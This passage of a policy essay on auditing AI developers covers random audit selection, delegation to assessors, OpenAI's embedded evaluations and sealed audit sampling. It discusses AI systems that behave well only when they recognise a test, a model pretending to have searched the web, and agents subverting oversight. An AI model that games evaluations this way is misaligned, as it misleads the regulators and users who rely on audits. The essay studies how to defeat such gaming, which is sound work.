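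If a regulator audits only where it has a tip, every audit tells the company that somebody talked. Adding audits by lot gives the source some cover, and the amount can be calculated. Let t be the chance, in the company's own estimate before any audit, that one of its staff has spoken. Let s be the chance that the regulator audits a deployment with a tip, and r the chance that it audits one without. When an audit arrives, the company's estimate becomes

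t × s / (t × s + (1 − t) × r)

Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that someone on its staff has tipped off the regulator. In the example where staff speak freely, a regulator that audits every deployment with a tip has about two audits left for the other 92, so the chance of an audit without a tip, r, is 2.4%. If the company is audited, it raises its estimate to 82%. A couple of random audits a year therefore give a source hardly any protection.

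The regulator could follow up only half of its tips, chosen at random, and spend the rest of its audits on deployments with no tips. The company's estimate would then rise only to 46%, but the regulator's chance of exposing a breach in a given year would fall from 48% to 29%. Where staff are afraid and tips are rare, most audits are random anyway, and the estimate rises to 59% even if the regulator follows up every tip.

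A regulator can better protect staff who send tips by making its audits look alike. If inspectors interview a random group of staff and request the same broad set of records every time, a company cannot tell from their questions which audit began with a tip. The regulator can also wait a few months before acting on a tip, unless the danger is urgent.

EU law makes it harder to keep a source's identity secret when the case involves a general-purpose model, because the AI Office must give reasons when it requests access, and those reasons may reveal who spoke. If the Office instead sent the same written questions to several developers on the same day, including some chosen at random, no developer could tell whose employee had prompted the questions.

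## Letting someone else choose the targets

A regulator that sends the same written questions to several developers still decides whom to ask and what to examine next. Through *delegation*, it can also hand those decisions, with or without the audit itself, to the company, an auditor the company pays, or an assessor who works inside the company for a few weeks or months.

Regulators delegate mainly because they lack staff. A private testing laboratory may also know the models better than officials do, and it can start work while a model is still in training. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring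 covers every deployment, as on the model. Apollo, which tests whether models deceive their developers, sells and promotes this kind of work, but an official who sees only the finished model still cannot check the monitoring.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, analyzes what a person loses by delegating. It distinguishes *formal authority*, the legal right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision, which tends to go to whoever has the information. A manager who knows nothing about the options usually approves whatever a well-informed subordinate proposes, so the subordinate has real authority.

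Suppose the law lets the regulator choose every audit target, but its staff can decide on their own which deployment to examine in only 20% of cases. If they accept the company's suggestion in the rest, the company chooses 80% of the targets.

Aghion and Tirole's model also shows when delegation is worth it. Let E be the chance that the regulator finds the best target by its own work, e the chance that the other party does, and α the chance that the other party's favourite target is also the regulator's. If the regulator keeps the final say, it ends up with the right target with probability

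E + (1 − E) × e × α

If the other party has the final say, and the regulator chooses only when the other party has no proposal, the probability is

e × α + (1 − e) × E

A regulator can gain from delegating only if the other party works harder when its choices are final. If the other party works equally hard either way, keeping the final say raises the regulator's chance of auditing the right target by E × e × (1 − α). Here E is the chance that the regulator finds the best target itself, e is the chance that the other party finds the target it considers best, and α is the chance that the two share priorities. Suppose E is 20%, and an independent assessor shares the regulator's priorities 80% of the time. The assessor finds its best target 50% of the time if officials can overrule it and 70% of the time if they can't. The regulator then gets the right target 52% of the time if it keeps control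 and 62% if it delegates.

The result is different if the regulator delegates to the company. A developer in breach already knows which deployments are bad and will never propose one, so e is 100% and α is zero. The regulator picks the right target 20% of the time if it keeps control and never if it delegates.

Aghion and Tirole assume that an uninformed choice could be disastrous, so the manager in their model accepts the subordinate's proposal. An uninformed regulator is in a better position because it can always refuse the company's suggestion and choose an audit target at random, which at worst wastes an audit.

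### Why the draw has to come last

In the running example, suppose that all 100 deployments belong to one developer, which knows which five are bad. If the developer chooses the ten audit targets, it will choose none of those five.

Letting the company veto some of the regulator's random picks can fail just as completely. Suppose the regulator draws 20 deployments at random and lets the company strike out ten, perhaps to protect trade secrets or to spare a hospital in the middle of a crisis. On average one of the 20 is bad, and there are never more than five. The company can therefore remove every bad deployment and still have at least five strikes left to use on good ones, so that the pattern looks innocent. The regulator then audits the other ten, which did come from a random draw, and finds nothing.

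Letting the company strike deployments before the draw does not help if struck deployments can no longer be drawn, because ten strikes from the full register would also remove all five. The company can safely have a say only if it gives its input before the draw and every deployment can still be drawn.

| Procedure for ten audits | Chance of exposing at least one breach |
|---|---|
| The company names all ten | 0% |
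| The regulator draws 20, then the company strikes ten | 0% |
| The company strikes ten from the register, then the regulator draws from the other 90 | 0% |
| The regulator draws ten, the company strikes any it likes, and the regulator draws replacements | 0.4% |
| The company names five, then the regulator draws five from the other 95 | 5.2% |
| The company sorts the register into ten groups of ten, then the regulator draws one group | 6.7% |
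| The regulator draws ten | 9.6% |

In the version with groups, the company sorts its deployments into groups and the regulator draws one group to audit. The company can put its five bad deployments in the same group, so the regulator usually misses them all. But when the regulator draws that group, it audits all five and has a 67% chance of exposing at least one. Each bad deployment still has a 2% chance of being exposed, the same as in a plain lottery, so the company's sorting does not weaken deterrence.

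A regulator can also accept objections without granting a veto. Suppose the company lists ten of its 100 deployments that it would rather keep out of the audit, and the regulator reserves three of its ten audits for that list. A listed deployment then has a 30% chance of an audit, compared with 7.8% for the others. A developer in breach would therefore leave its non-compliant deployments off the list, and accepting objections would lower their chance of an audit only slightly, from 10% to 7.8%.

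### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft but has long allowed manufacturers' employees to make many of its findings. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2004 that people and companies acting for the FAA did more than 90% of its certification work. While Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees had this role, and an FAA office of around 45 people oversaw them. The FAA could keep any part of the work for itself, but by November 2016 it had left 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to a 2020 report by the Department of Transportation's inspector general.

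The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push its nose down without a pilot's command. Boeing presented it as an addition to an existing system. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit on how far it could move the tail surface at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The inspector general found that the FAA's test pilots knew of the change, but key certification engineers and the staff who set pilot training requirements said they did not. On each of two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings from a single sensor set off the software, and 346 people died in total.

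In 2019 a panel of the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to independently assess the checks Boeing proposed. Information about it had reached separate groups in fragments. The inspector general's 2021 report added that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the software until after the first crash. So although the FAA had formal authority to examine MCAS closely, it relied on Boeing's description to decide whether to do so.

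The House transportation committee's final report, from September 2020, describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake. The pilot judged the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew of the test, but the committee found no sign that anyone told the agency. In a 2016 survey inside Boeing, 39% of respondents said they perceived potential undue pressure.

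These investigations explain one failure and do not measure how often delegation fails. American airlines had an excellent safety record under the same system for years. Congress kept delegation but changed it in a December 2020 law. The law requires manufacturers to disclose systems that move the flight controls without a pilot's command, and it limits what the FAA may delegate for critical design features until the agency has checked the assumptions behind them. An AI regulator could copy the disclosure rule by listing the kinds of changes that developers must always report, such as a new tool or wider permissions for an agent, even if they consider them unimportant.

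### An auditor whom the company pays

A private auditor has no product to defend, but it needs customers. In Gujarat, large factories had to hire a private auditor every year and send the results to the pollution regulator, which also took part in the inspection experiment described earlier. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

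They worked with 473 plants over two years and assigned about half of them at random to the new rules:

- The researchers allotted an auditor to each plant at random.
- A common pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, so plants no longer paid them.
- Technicians went back to a random sample of plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

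Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine soot and dust). Repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the dirtiest ones improved.

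Some auditors worked for plants in both groups at once, and they reported more honestly under the new rules. This is good evidence that the old rules caused the false reports, since the auditors' skill was the same in both groups. The experiment is weaker evidence of which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together. The state adopted random assignment for its audits in 2015.

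Technicians could repeat the measurements because a chimney emits much the same smoke a week later. An AI system may have changed by then, so anyone who rechecks an auditor's work needs the same version of the system and the same records.

The regulator in Gujarat also gained from taking away the plants' choice of auditor. Suppose there are five auditing firms, whose chances of finding a breach are 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, and every deployment gets an audit each year. With the standing example's fine of 15 million euros and gain of 2 million:

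| Who picks the auditor | Average chance of finding a breach | Expected fine |
|---|---|---|
| The company picks the most lenient | 10% | €1.5 million |
| The regulator offers three at random and the company picks one | 15% | €2.25 million |
| The company rejects two, then the regulator draws from the other three | 20% | €3 million |
| The regulator draws from all five | 30% | €4.5 million |

A breach is profitable only in the top row. A company can have some influence over who audits it and still face a fine large enough to deter a breach, but this would no longer hold if auditors knew that companies were comparing them. The firm with the 50% detection rate would get no work from companies in breach, and would be pressed to become more lenient or leave the market. Illinois, for example, lets the developer hire the auditor.

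### Private regulators and how to pay them

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed going further with *regulatory markets*. The government would set the results it wants and license private regulators, and each AI company would have to buy the services of one. That regulator would then choose what to examine and how.

California lawmakers took up a related idea in SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025. As introduced, the bill let the state's attorney general designate private bodies, which supporters now mostly call independent verification organisations, to certify AI models. A developer with a certificate would have had a defence against lawsuits over injuries or property damage that the model caused. This defence would give developers a reason to volunteer, which a fine does not, but it would also make a certificate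 valuable to them even if the audit was poor. A developer whose system behaves well only under examination would gain the most, because it would be protected from lawsuits over harm the system went on to cause. The attorney general could withdraw a body's designation, but would first have to learn that its certificates were unreliable.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is a House bill that would make state duties on frontier developers federal. If Congress adopted Illinois's rule on who picks the auditor unchanged, developers across the country could seek out lenient auditors.

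Paying private regulators the wrong way can also easily make them worse. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a regulatory market in which companies and private regulators gradually copy whichever strategies earn the most. It warns about *bounty incentives*, which reward a private regulator only when it catches unsafe behaviour. Companies learn how closely each regulator checks and behave safely under a diligent one, which then catches nobody and earns no bounty.

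An invented case, with the same fine and gain as the standing example, shows how this happens. A private regulator oversees 50 deployments and audits ten a year, and five of the developers are tempted to breach. For 200,000 euros a year, the regulator can test well enough to find every breach in the deployments it audits. A developer that breaches then has a 20% chance of being caught and an expected fine of 3 million euros, so all five comply and the regulator earns no bounties. If the regulator saves the money, its audits find a breach only 20% of the time when there is one. The expected fine falls to 0.6 million euros and all five developers breach. The regulator then audits one of the five a year on average and catches one every five years. With a bounty of 1 million euros per catch, the careless regulator earns an average of 200,000 euros a year and the careful one loses 200,000. Doubling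 the bounty raises the careless regulator's earnings to 400,000 euros a year and doesn't change the careful one's loss.

Bova and colleagues recommend *vigilant incentives* instead, under which the government pays the regulator unless it finds that the regulator missed a breach it should have caught. In the same case, the careless regulator misses at least one breach among its ten audits in about 59% of years. If the government finds out half the time, the regulator loses its fee in about 30% of years. With a fee of 1 million, that costs it 300,000 a year on average, more than it saves by being careless.

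The model is theoretical and uses no data from real auditors. Its recommendation also works only if the government can discover what the private regulator missed, for example by repeating a random sample of the regulator's audits, as the technicians did in Gujarat. So a government that delegates to save staff still has to keep enough of its own experts to check the regulator's work.

### Assessors inside OpenAI

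In 2026 AI companies began to let outside assessors work on their premises. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that in September frontier companies committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access to their training, testing and deployment. According to the blog thezvi, Anthropic pledged this first, and Sam Altman of OpenAI followed on 12 September.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents the agreements partly as a way to meet its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI had already set out the questions it wanted outsiders to answer. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that the company had published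 four areas and seven principles for assessors, including time to fix a problem before the assessors publish it.

| Assessor | Question | What OpenAI opens up | Who picks the targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would OpenAI's safeguards detect it? | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | Apollo designs its tests; OpenAI selects the material |
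| METR | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far? | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI chose the run; METR sets its own priorities within it |
| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's own tests of its models' conduct? | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts | OpenAI selects the tests and decides on requests for more |
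| Goodfire | What do the models' internals reveal during training? | Internal models and systems | Its findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

In every case OpenAI set or agreed to the scope, and the assessors have varying freedom to choose targets within it. METR has the most freedom. However, it had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope is narrower.

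"The largest run" is a rule that outsiders can understand, and it leaves OpenAI less room to pick a flattering example than a free choice would. The rule is also reasonable, since more training might produce more misbehaviour. But OpenAI chose it, and auditing only the largest run would not reveal problems in the smaller ones. In terms of the standing example, OpenAI has picked the deployment and METR has picked the logs.

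Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team will examine whether training rewards models for subverting oversight, whether tests can provoke this behavior, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. The question about internal use is the hardest for an outside tester to answer, and it depends most on which records are chosen.

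Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most precise terms. Transluce's staff have six weeks from early December, and OpenAI must approve each staff member, screening for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. It can ask for more access during the assessment, and will publicly report what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. It may not publish anything about models that only OpenAI's staff use. The complete findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the published terms don't provide for a regulator to receive a copy. Transluce warns that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

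These terms are better than the earlier ones because Apollo and Transluce may now state publicly how redactions or refusals limit their conclusions. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explained that the company reviewed and approved outside testers' publications, and the contract excerpts it printed required written approval in advance. For three weeks from July 2026, METR and Redwood Research each had one researcher inside OpenAI to examine its monitoring of AI agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary, and the two organisations could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

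### Findings that rest on what staff say

Under the strictest of its terms, which thezvi quotes, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose this and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions.

A sensible reason for such a rule is that an engineer's account may be mistaken. The rule also leaves Apollo free to use a conversation to decide where to look. If an engineer mentions that one product's logs are missing, Apollo can ask for them and publish what they contain without an attestation, subject to redactions.

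The rule does harm when no independent proof exists or OpenAI withholds it. For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that managers decided not to investigate a worrying result. If no document confirmed this, OpenAI would have to attest to its own managers' decision. If it refused, readers would learn that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, but not what it was. They could not infer much from the refusal, because OpenAI might have been protecting a trade secret. Apollo could make refusals more informative by publishing how many attestations it requested, how many OpenAI declined, and the reason given each time.

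The limits on whom Apollo may talk to matter more for choosing targets. Apollo may speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must bring in OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer with a concern therefore has to reveal it to OpenAI first, weeks after the company dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom says he was dismissed for his contact with METR. The assessors also cannot read Slack, the company's internal messaging system, according to Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale, a research group that has criticised the agreements. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, that no standards for such assessments exist yet, and that it expects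 to deepen the relationships.

Under its arrangement with Anthropic, METR starts with access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees, except to model architectures. OpenAI gives its assessors a list of what they may see, and they ask for additions. An outsider who starts with broad access can find a record nobody thought to mention, while one who has to ask for it must already suspect that it exists. Neither arrangement gives the public a say in who the assessors are.

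### Whether the pilots can be independent

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and gives each assessor different terms. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but Transluce's own announcement supports much of the criticism. thezvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which an auditor in Illinois will have to check.

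OpenAI and Apollo began disputing the scope of the audit before the pilots had produced any findings. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote in early December that OpenAI was treating part of one model's training as the whole scope of the assessment. Mark Chen, who leads research at OpenAI, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither named a request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders cannot yet tell how much of the disagreement is about access and how much is about the pace of negotiations. Nightingale expects Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

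Such a report would help a regulator by showing that six specialists with four months inside the company could not verify a claim. The regulator could then use its own powers to demand the missing records. It would be much worse if an assessor hoping for another invitation published a reassuring answer to a narrower question. OpenAI promises in its 2025 terms that no payment depends on an assessment's results, but an invitation to the next one might. Dependence can also grow in other ways. thezvi cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined.

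A regulator could use an outside assessor's expertise and still control the choice of targets by writing the terms of the audit itself. It could assign the assessor from a list of qualified ones, as in Gujarat, and pay the assessor from a levy on all large developers. The company would submit a complete list of its training runs and the staff who worked on them, along with any objections, before the regulator randomly selected which runs to examine and which staff to interview. The assessor could then follow the evidence beyond that sample, and would send its full report to the regulator and the company on the same day.

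## Drawing a sample that cannot be recognised

Whoever chooses the deployment, an auditor must then choose which of its requests to examine. An assistant with thousands of users will fail on some requests, so a rule for it usually limits how often it may fail. The auditor examines a sample and infers the failure rate for the rest. This works only if the system treats the sampled requests like all the others, which a scrutiny-dependent system does not do.

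### What recognised cases do to an audit

Suppose a rule allows an assistant to fail on at most 5% of requests, and its true failure rate is 8%. The auditor examines 200 cases and passes the system if it fails on at most four. The auditor has set an *error level* of 5%, so a system exactly at the limit should pass by luck at most one time in 20. Such a system would have four or fewer failures in 2.6% of audits and five or fewer in 6.2%, so four is the most the auditor can allow.

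If the assistant cannot tell the auditor's cases from ordinary ones, it passes the audit 0.03% of the time. Suppose instead that the standing example's 80% recognition rate applies to single cases rather than whole audits, and that the assistant never fails on a case it recognises. It still fails on 8% of the fifth it doesn't recognise. The auditor then finds a failure rate of 0.2 × 8% = 1.6%, or about three failures in 200 cases, and the assistant passes 78% of the time.

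A larger sample makes this worse:

| Cases examined | Failures allowed | Chance that a good system (2% failures) passes | Chance that the 8% system passes, nothing recognised | The same, 80% of cases recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 40% | 0.2% | 52% |
| 200 | 4 | 63% | less than 0.1% | 78% |
| 400 | 12 | 94% | less than 0.1% | 99% |

The audit needs a large sample because with 100 cases most good systems would fail by bad luck. But a larger sample only makes the auditor surer of the failure rate in the sample, which here is lower than the true rate. In this example, the visible failure rate is exactly 5% at a recognition rate of 37.5%. Above that recognition rate, every additional case brings the bad system closer to a certain pass.

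deVadoss calculated the effect for a less skilful system, which fails 60% less often on the cases it recognises instead of never failing on them. Its true failure rate is 6%, the limit is 5%, and the auditor examines 400 cases with a stricter error level of 2.5%. The system passes 0.2% of the time if it recognises nothing, 8.7% if it recognises half the cases and 74.3% if it recognises all of them. Making tests harder to recognise therefore helps a good deal, even if some cases still give themselves away.

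### Sealing the sample before the traffic arrives

The *sealed audit* that deVadoss proposes uses no test cases at all. The auditor examines real requests and keeps secret which ones:

1. The auditor draws at random which of the deployment's coming requests to examine, such as 200 of the next 100,000, and lists their numbers.
2. Before the first request arrives, the auditor publishes a *commitment*, a short code computed from the list and a random string. Nobody can work out the list from the code, and the auditor cannot find a different list that produces the same code.
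3. The system handles the requests as usual, and the company logs them.
4. Afterwards, an independent judge decides for each of the 200 whether the system failed.
5. The auditor publishes the list and the random string with the results, so that anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the list is the original one.

The auditor drew the list without regard to the content of the requests, and the code reveals nothing about the list, so nothing the system can observe while handling a request indicates whether that request is in the sample. Its behaviour therefore cannot depend on whether a request is sampled, and the sampled requests have the same expected failure rate as the rest. The assistant with a true failure rate of 8% again passes 0.03% of the time, however good it is at spotting tests.

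The last step protects the company, because an auditor who could choose the list afterwards could fill it with the worst failures. In the running example, if sealed audits exposed every breach they covered, ten audits chosen at random would expose at least one breach in 42% of years, up from 9.6%.

A regulator could also use the sealed sample to grade private evaluators, with the scoring rule that deVadoss applies to declared uses. The evaluator who said 8% would score best on live requests, but the one who said 1.6% would score best on tests that the assistant recognises. A regulator that checks evaluators against more tests of that kind would therefore reward inaccurate estimates.

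The guarantee depends on several conditions. The first is that the judges are independent, and deVadoss has no technical remedy if the company controls the judging. If the company's own staff judged the 200 cases and overlooked four failures out of five, the recorded failure rate would again be 1.6% and the assistant would pass 78% of the time. The judges must also work without the assistant noticing, because if it could see which records they opened, it might guess which kinds of request matter.

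The second condition is that the log is complete and unaltered. The proof covers only what the system does with a request, so a company that learned the list before handing over its records could still repair the 200 entries. A regulator could prevent this by making the company deposit a code for each day's log, computed in the same way as the auditor's commitment, because any later edit to the log would change its code. The code cannot show that the log was complete when it was deposited. Checking that requires comparing the log with a second record, as the investigators at OpenAI did with the agents' message board.

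Users also have a claim to privacy, because the auditor reads what real people wrote. Removing names helps, and sampling only 200 requests out of 100,000 affects few people. Letting users opt out could skew the sample. If people who ask about their health opt out more often than others, the sample will contain too few medical questions.

Some failures do not appear in any log. For example, a record of a rejected job application does not show whether the applicant would have done the job well. The method has been tried only in simulation, and deVadoss suggests starting with software agents, whose work a program can check.

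### Secret and announced dates

A sealed list hides which requests the auditor will examine, but the company may still know which weeks they come from. If it knew the sample covered the second week of March, it could tighten its filters for every customer that week. The sample would then be accurate for that week but misleading about the rest of the year.

Air pollution in the United States follows this pattern. The Environmental Protection Agency lets many monitoring sites measure fine dust only one day in six and publishes the calendar a year ahead. By its 1993 estimate, this schedule costs about $21,000 a year per site instead of $41,000. Counties that exceed the limits face stricter permits for their factories and may lose federal highway money. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) uses data from a NASA satellite that passes over every morning and records how much sunlight airborne particles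 block. Few other things run on a six-day cycle, so the monitoring schedule probably causes any difference between monitored and unmonitored days.

From 2001 to 2013, the air around these sites held 1.6% less particle pollution on monitored days than on unmonitored days. The gap was more than 7% where a county's recent readings had come close to the legal limit, and almost zero when the same county's air had recently been good. Zou found no gap around sites that measure every day, and the gap disappeared where a monitor had closed. On monitored days, officials in a sample of 346 cities and metropolitan areas were also 10% more likely to issue a public warning asking people to pollute less. Nobody falsified a reading in these cases, and the air itself was cleaner when it was measured.

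Rotating the checks can help. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in Rajasthan, India, in which some police stations kept their drink-driving checkpoint at the best location and others moved it among three. Rotating checkpoints cut accidents at night by 17% and deaths by 25%, while fixed ones had no significant effect because drivers had learned where they were.

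*A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a company that files a compliance figure every six months for six years. In the main schedules, the auditor checks four of the 12 reports. The company reports honestly on the dates it knows the auditor will check and improves its figure by five percentage points on the others. It is never caught under any of the five audit policies tested, including one that draws the dates at random and then discloses them.

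When the auditor kept the random dates private, a company that always misreported was caught in all 30 runs, usually within the first three reports. A company that guessed four dates and reported honestly on those was also caught in every run, as expected, since its chance of guessing all four correctly was 1 in 495. A company that misreported only once in the six years would still escape two times in three. The simulation includes no fines or profits, and the zero detection rate follows from its assumptions, so the results don't show how many real companies would behave this way.

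Once a year, a regulator could publish a single sealed commitment for the whole register, fixing which deployments, weeks and requests it will examine. Every developer would have to keep its logs, and none would know whether its deployment was on the list. Judging 200 cases spread over a year takes no more work than judging 200 from one week. The AI Office has to give reasons when it requests access to a model, but a request about traffic from months ago would warn the developer too late for it to change how it handled that traffic.

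Regulators sometimes do better to announce what they will test than to keep it secret. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, asked when teachers should announce what an exam will cover, and compared the problem to deterring speeding drivers. Suppose a developer has to prevent ten kinds of failure, the regulator can test for two a year, and the fine for each failure found is 15 million euros. If the regulator keeps its choice secret, each kind has a 20% chance of being tested, so failing to prevent it carries an expected fine of 3 million. If prevention costs 2 million per kind, the developer will prevent all ten. If it costs 4 million, the developer will prevent none, and the regulator would do better to announce which two it will test, because the developer would then prevent those two.

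This matches Lazear's conclusion that teachers should announce the exact requirements to pupils who find learning hard. But the developer then ignores the other eight kinds of failure. A regulator with few auditors could announce the subject and keep the cases secret. For example, it might tell developers that it will examine medical advice this year, then seal a sample of live medical questions. Developers would know where to improve but could not prepare for particular questions.

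### Replaying real conversations before release

A sealed audit finds failures that have already happened to real users. A model has no live traffic to sample before its release, so Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested a substitute at OpenAI, described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new model then wrote the next reply, and an AI grader checked it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

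One experiment on evaluation awareness collected GPT-5.2's replies in real use, in replayed conversations and in conventional tests, including coding tasks, mathematics problems and scenarios designed to provoke misconduct. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 judged whether each transcript came from a test. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the real one, or about 14% at most. Many of the conventional tests were recognisable from their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py".

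GPT-5.2 also reasoned about oversight or grading in 0.12% of real conversations and in 0.84% to 76% of the conventional tests, depending on the type of test. The rate in replayed conversations was again within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones.

This comparison was easier than a real pre-release check because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations that GPT-5.2 had begun. A new model would see earlier replies written in another model's style and might notice. The results for GPT-5.4 are somewhat reassuring. When it continued conversations begun by GPT-5.2, it referred in its reasoning to being tested in 2.7 of every 100,000 replies, compared with 2.2 after release. These rates don't include any awareness that the model did not put into words.

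When the frequency of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, Williams and colleagues predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. But their predicted rates for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that it would behave like its predecessor. The worst error concerned using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched, which they predicted in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies but which occurred in 35.2. They attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the replay and the live service. A regulator that relied on such a forecast would have to check it against real traffic after release.

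Most of what the method needs is available only to the developer: recent conversations, the unreleased model, the tools it will use and, for some kinds of deception, its private reasoning. Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because they edit files and call other services. For 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, the researchers had another model imitate the tools' replies. They gave it a copy of the code as it stood at the time, records of past replies and read-only access to outside services. A model asked to pick the genuine session out of two chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, which is close to guessing. When the imitating model didn't have these aids, the judging model chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time.

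Outsiders can run a rougher version of the exercise. Williams and colleagues did so with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. The predicted rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. A regulator with access to the model could use this method to check a developer's forecast without requesting anything else. It would learn little about agents, though. OpenAI's own sample also left out business customers and users who had not let the company use their data.

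A catastrophe that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a replay of one million, so auditors still need deliberately difficult tests for such rare failures, even if models recognise that they are being tested.

### When one harmful item can stand in for another

A company can also pass an audit by altering the content it shows, without changing how its system treats auditors. Suppose a regulator judges a video platform by the average harmfulness score that an automatic detector gives its recommendations. Such detectors are sensitive to wording, so the platform can lower its score without reducing the harm by paraphrasing a harmful post or giving a video a new caption.

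*Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) uses an invented catalogue with three kinds of harmful item. The original version of each scores between 0.85 and 0.95, and a reworded version scores between 0.10 and 0.15. The average score of the platform's recommendations may not exceed 0.20. If the auditor scores each item directly, the platform can recommend only reworded harmful items and still pass, with an average of 0.15.

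Their remedy, the *semantic envelope*, has the auditor first publish groups of items that mean the same thing, and then give every item the highest score in its group. Rewording no longer lowers the score. In the example, a platform that chose its recommendations to maximise engagement under the same limit would recommend 7.4% harmful items instead of 100%. The auditor also gets a guarantee that holds whatever the platform does:

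share of harmful items ≤ average score / lowest group maximum among the harmful groups

Here that is 0.20/0.85, or 23.5%. Across 500 randomly generated catalogues, harmful items made up 11.6% of recommendations on average. Scoring each item by its group's average also stops the swapping, but it let through 26.6%.

The guarantee fails if the detector misses a whole group. If the highest score in one harmful group is 0.05, the formula gives 0.20/0.05 = 400%, which rules out nothing. It also fails if the auditor groups harmless items with harmful ones, or if the platform invents a wording that is not in the published groups. Burnat and Davidson do not model bargaining over the groups, which a real platform would surely try.

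An auditor of a chatbot could apply the same idea to requests. It would group different ways of asking for the same dangerous help, and count the group as a failure if the chatbot complied with any of them. Training a model to refuse the wordings in a well-known test would not help a developer unless the model also refused the others. Developers would object that a model that refuses the usual wordings could fail because of one odd one, so the regulator should allow for this stricter count when it sets the limit on failures.

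A dishonest developer might swap the answers instead, sending the auditor the model's reply to a safer question. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained detectors to catch this on 1,500 small classifiers. Access to the model's internals was decisive, and the layers closest to the input helped most. When the task was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people, the number of queries and the auditor's computing power mattered more than access. Extra queries are therefore a fair substitute for internal access when an auditor is measuring unequal treatment, but a poor one when it is checking for swapped answers.

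### Small groups and small samples

An overall failure rate can hide a group of users whom the system serves badly. Suppose 1% of an assistant's requests are in a minority language. The assistant fails on 15% of those and 2% of the rest, so its overall failure rate is 2.1%, under the 5% limit. deVadoss calculates that an audit of 400 cases passes the assistant 85% of the time, and an audit of 1,600 almost always does. The 400 cases include only about four in the minority language, too few to estimate the failure rate for that group.

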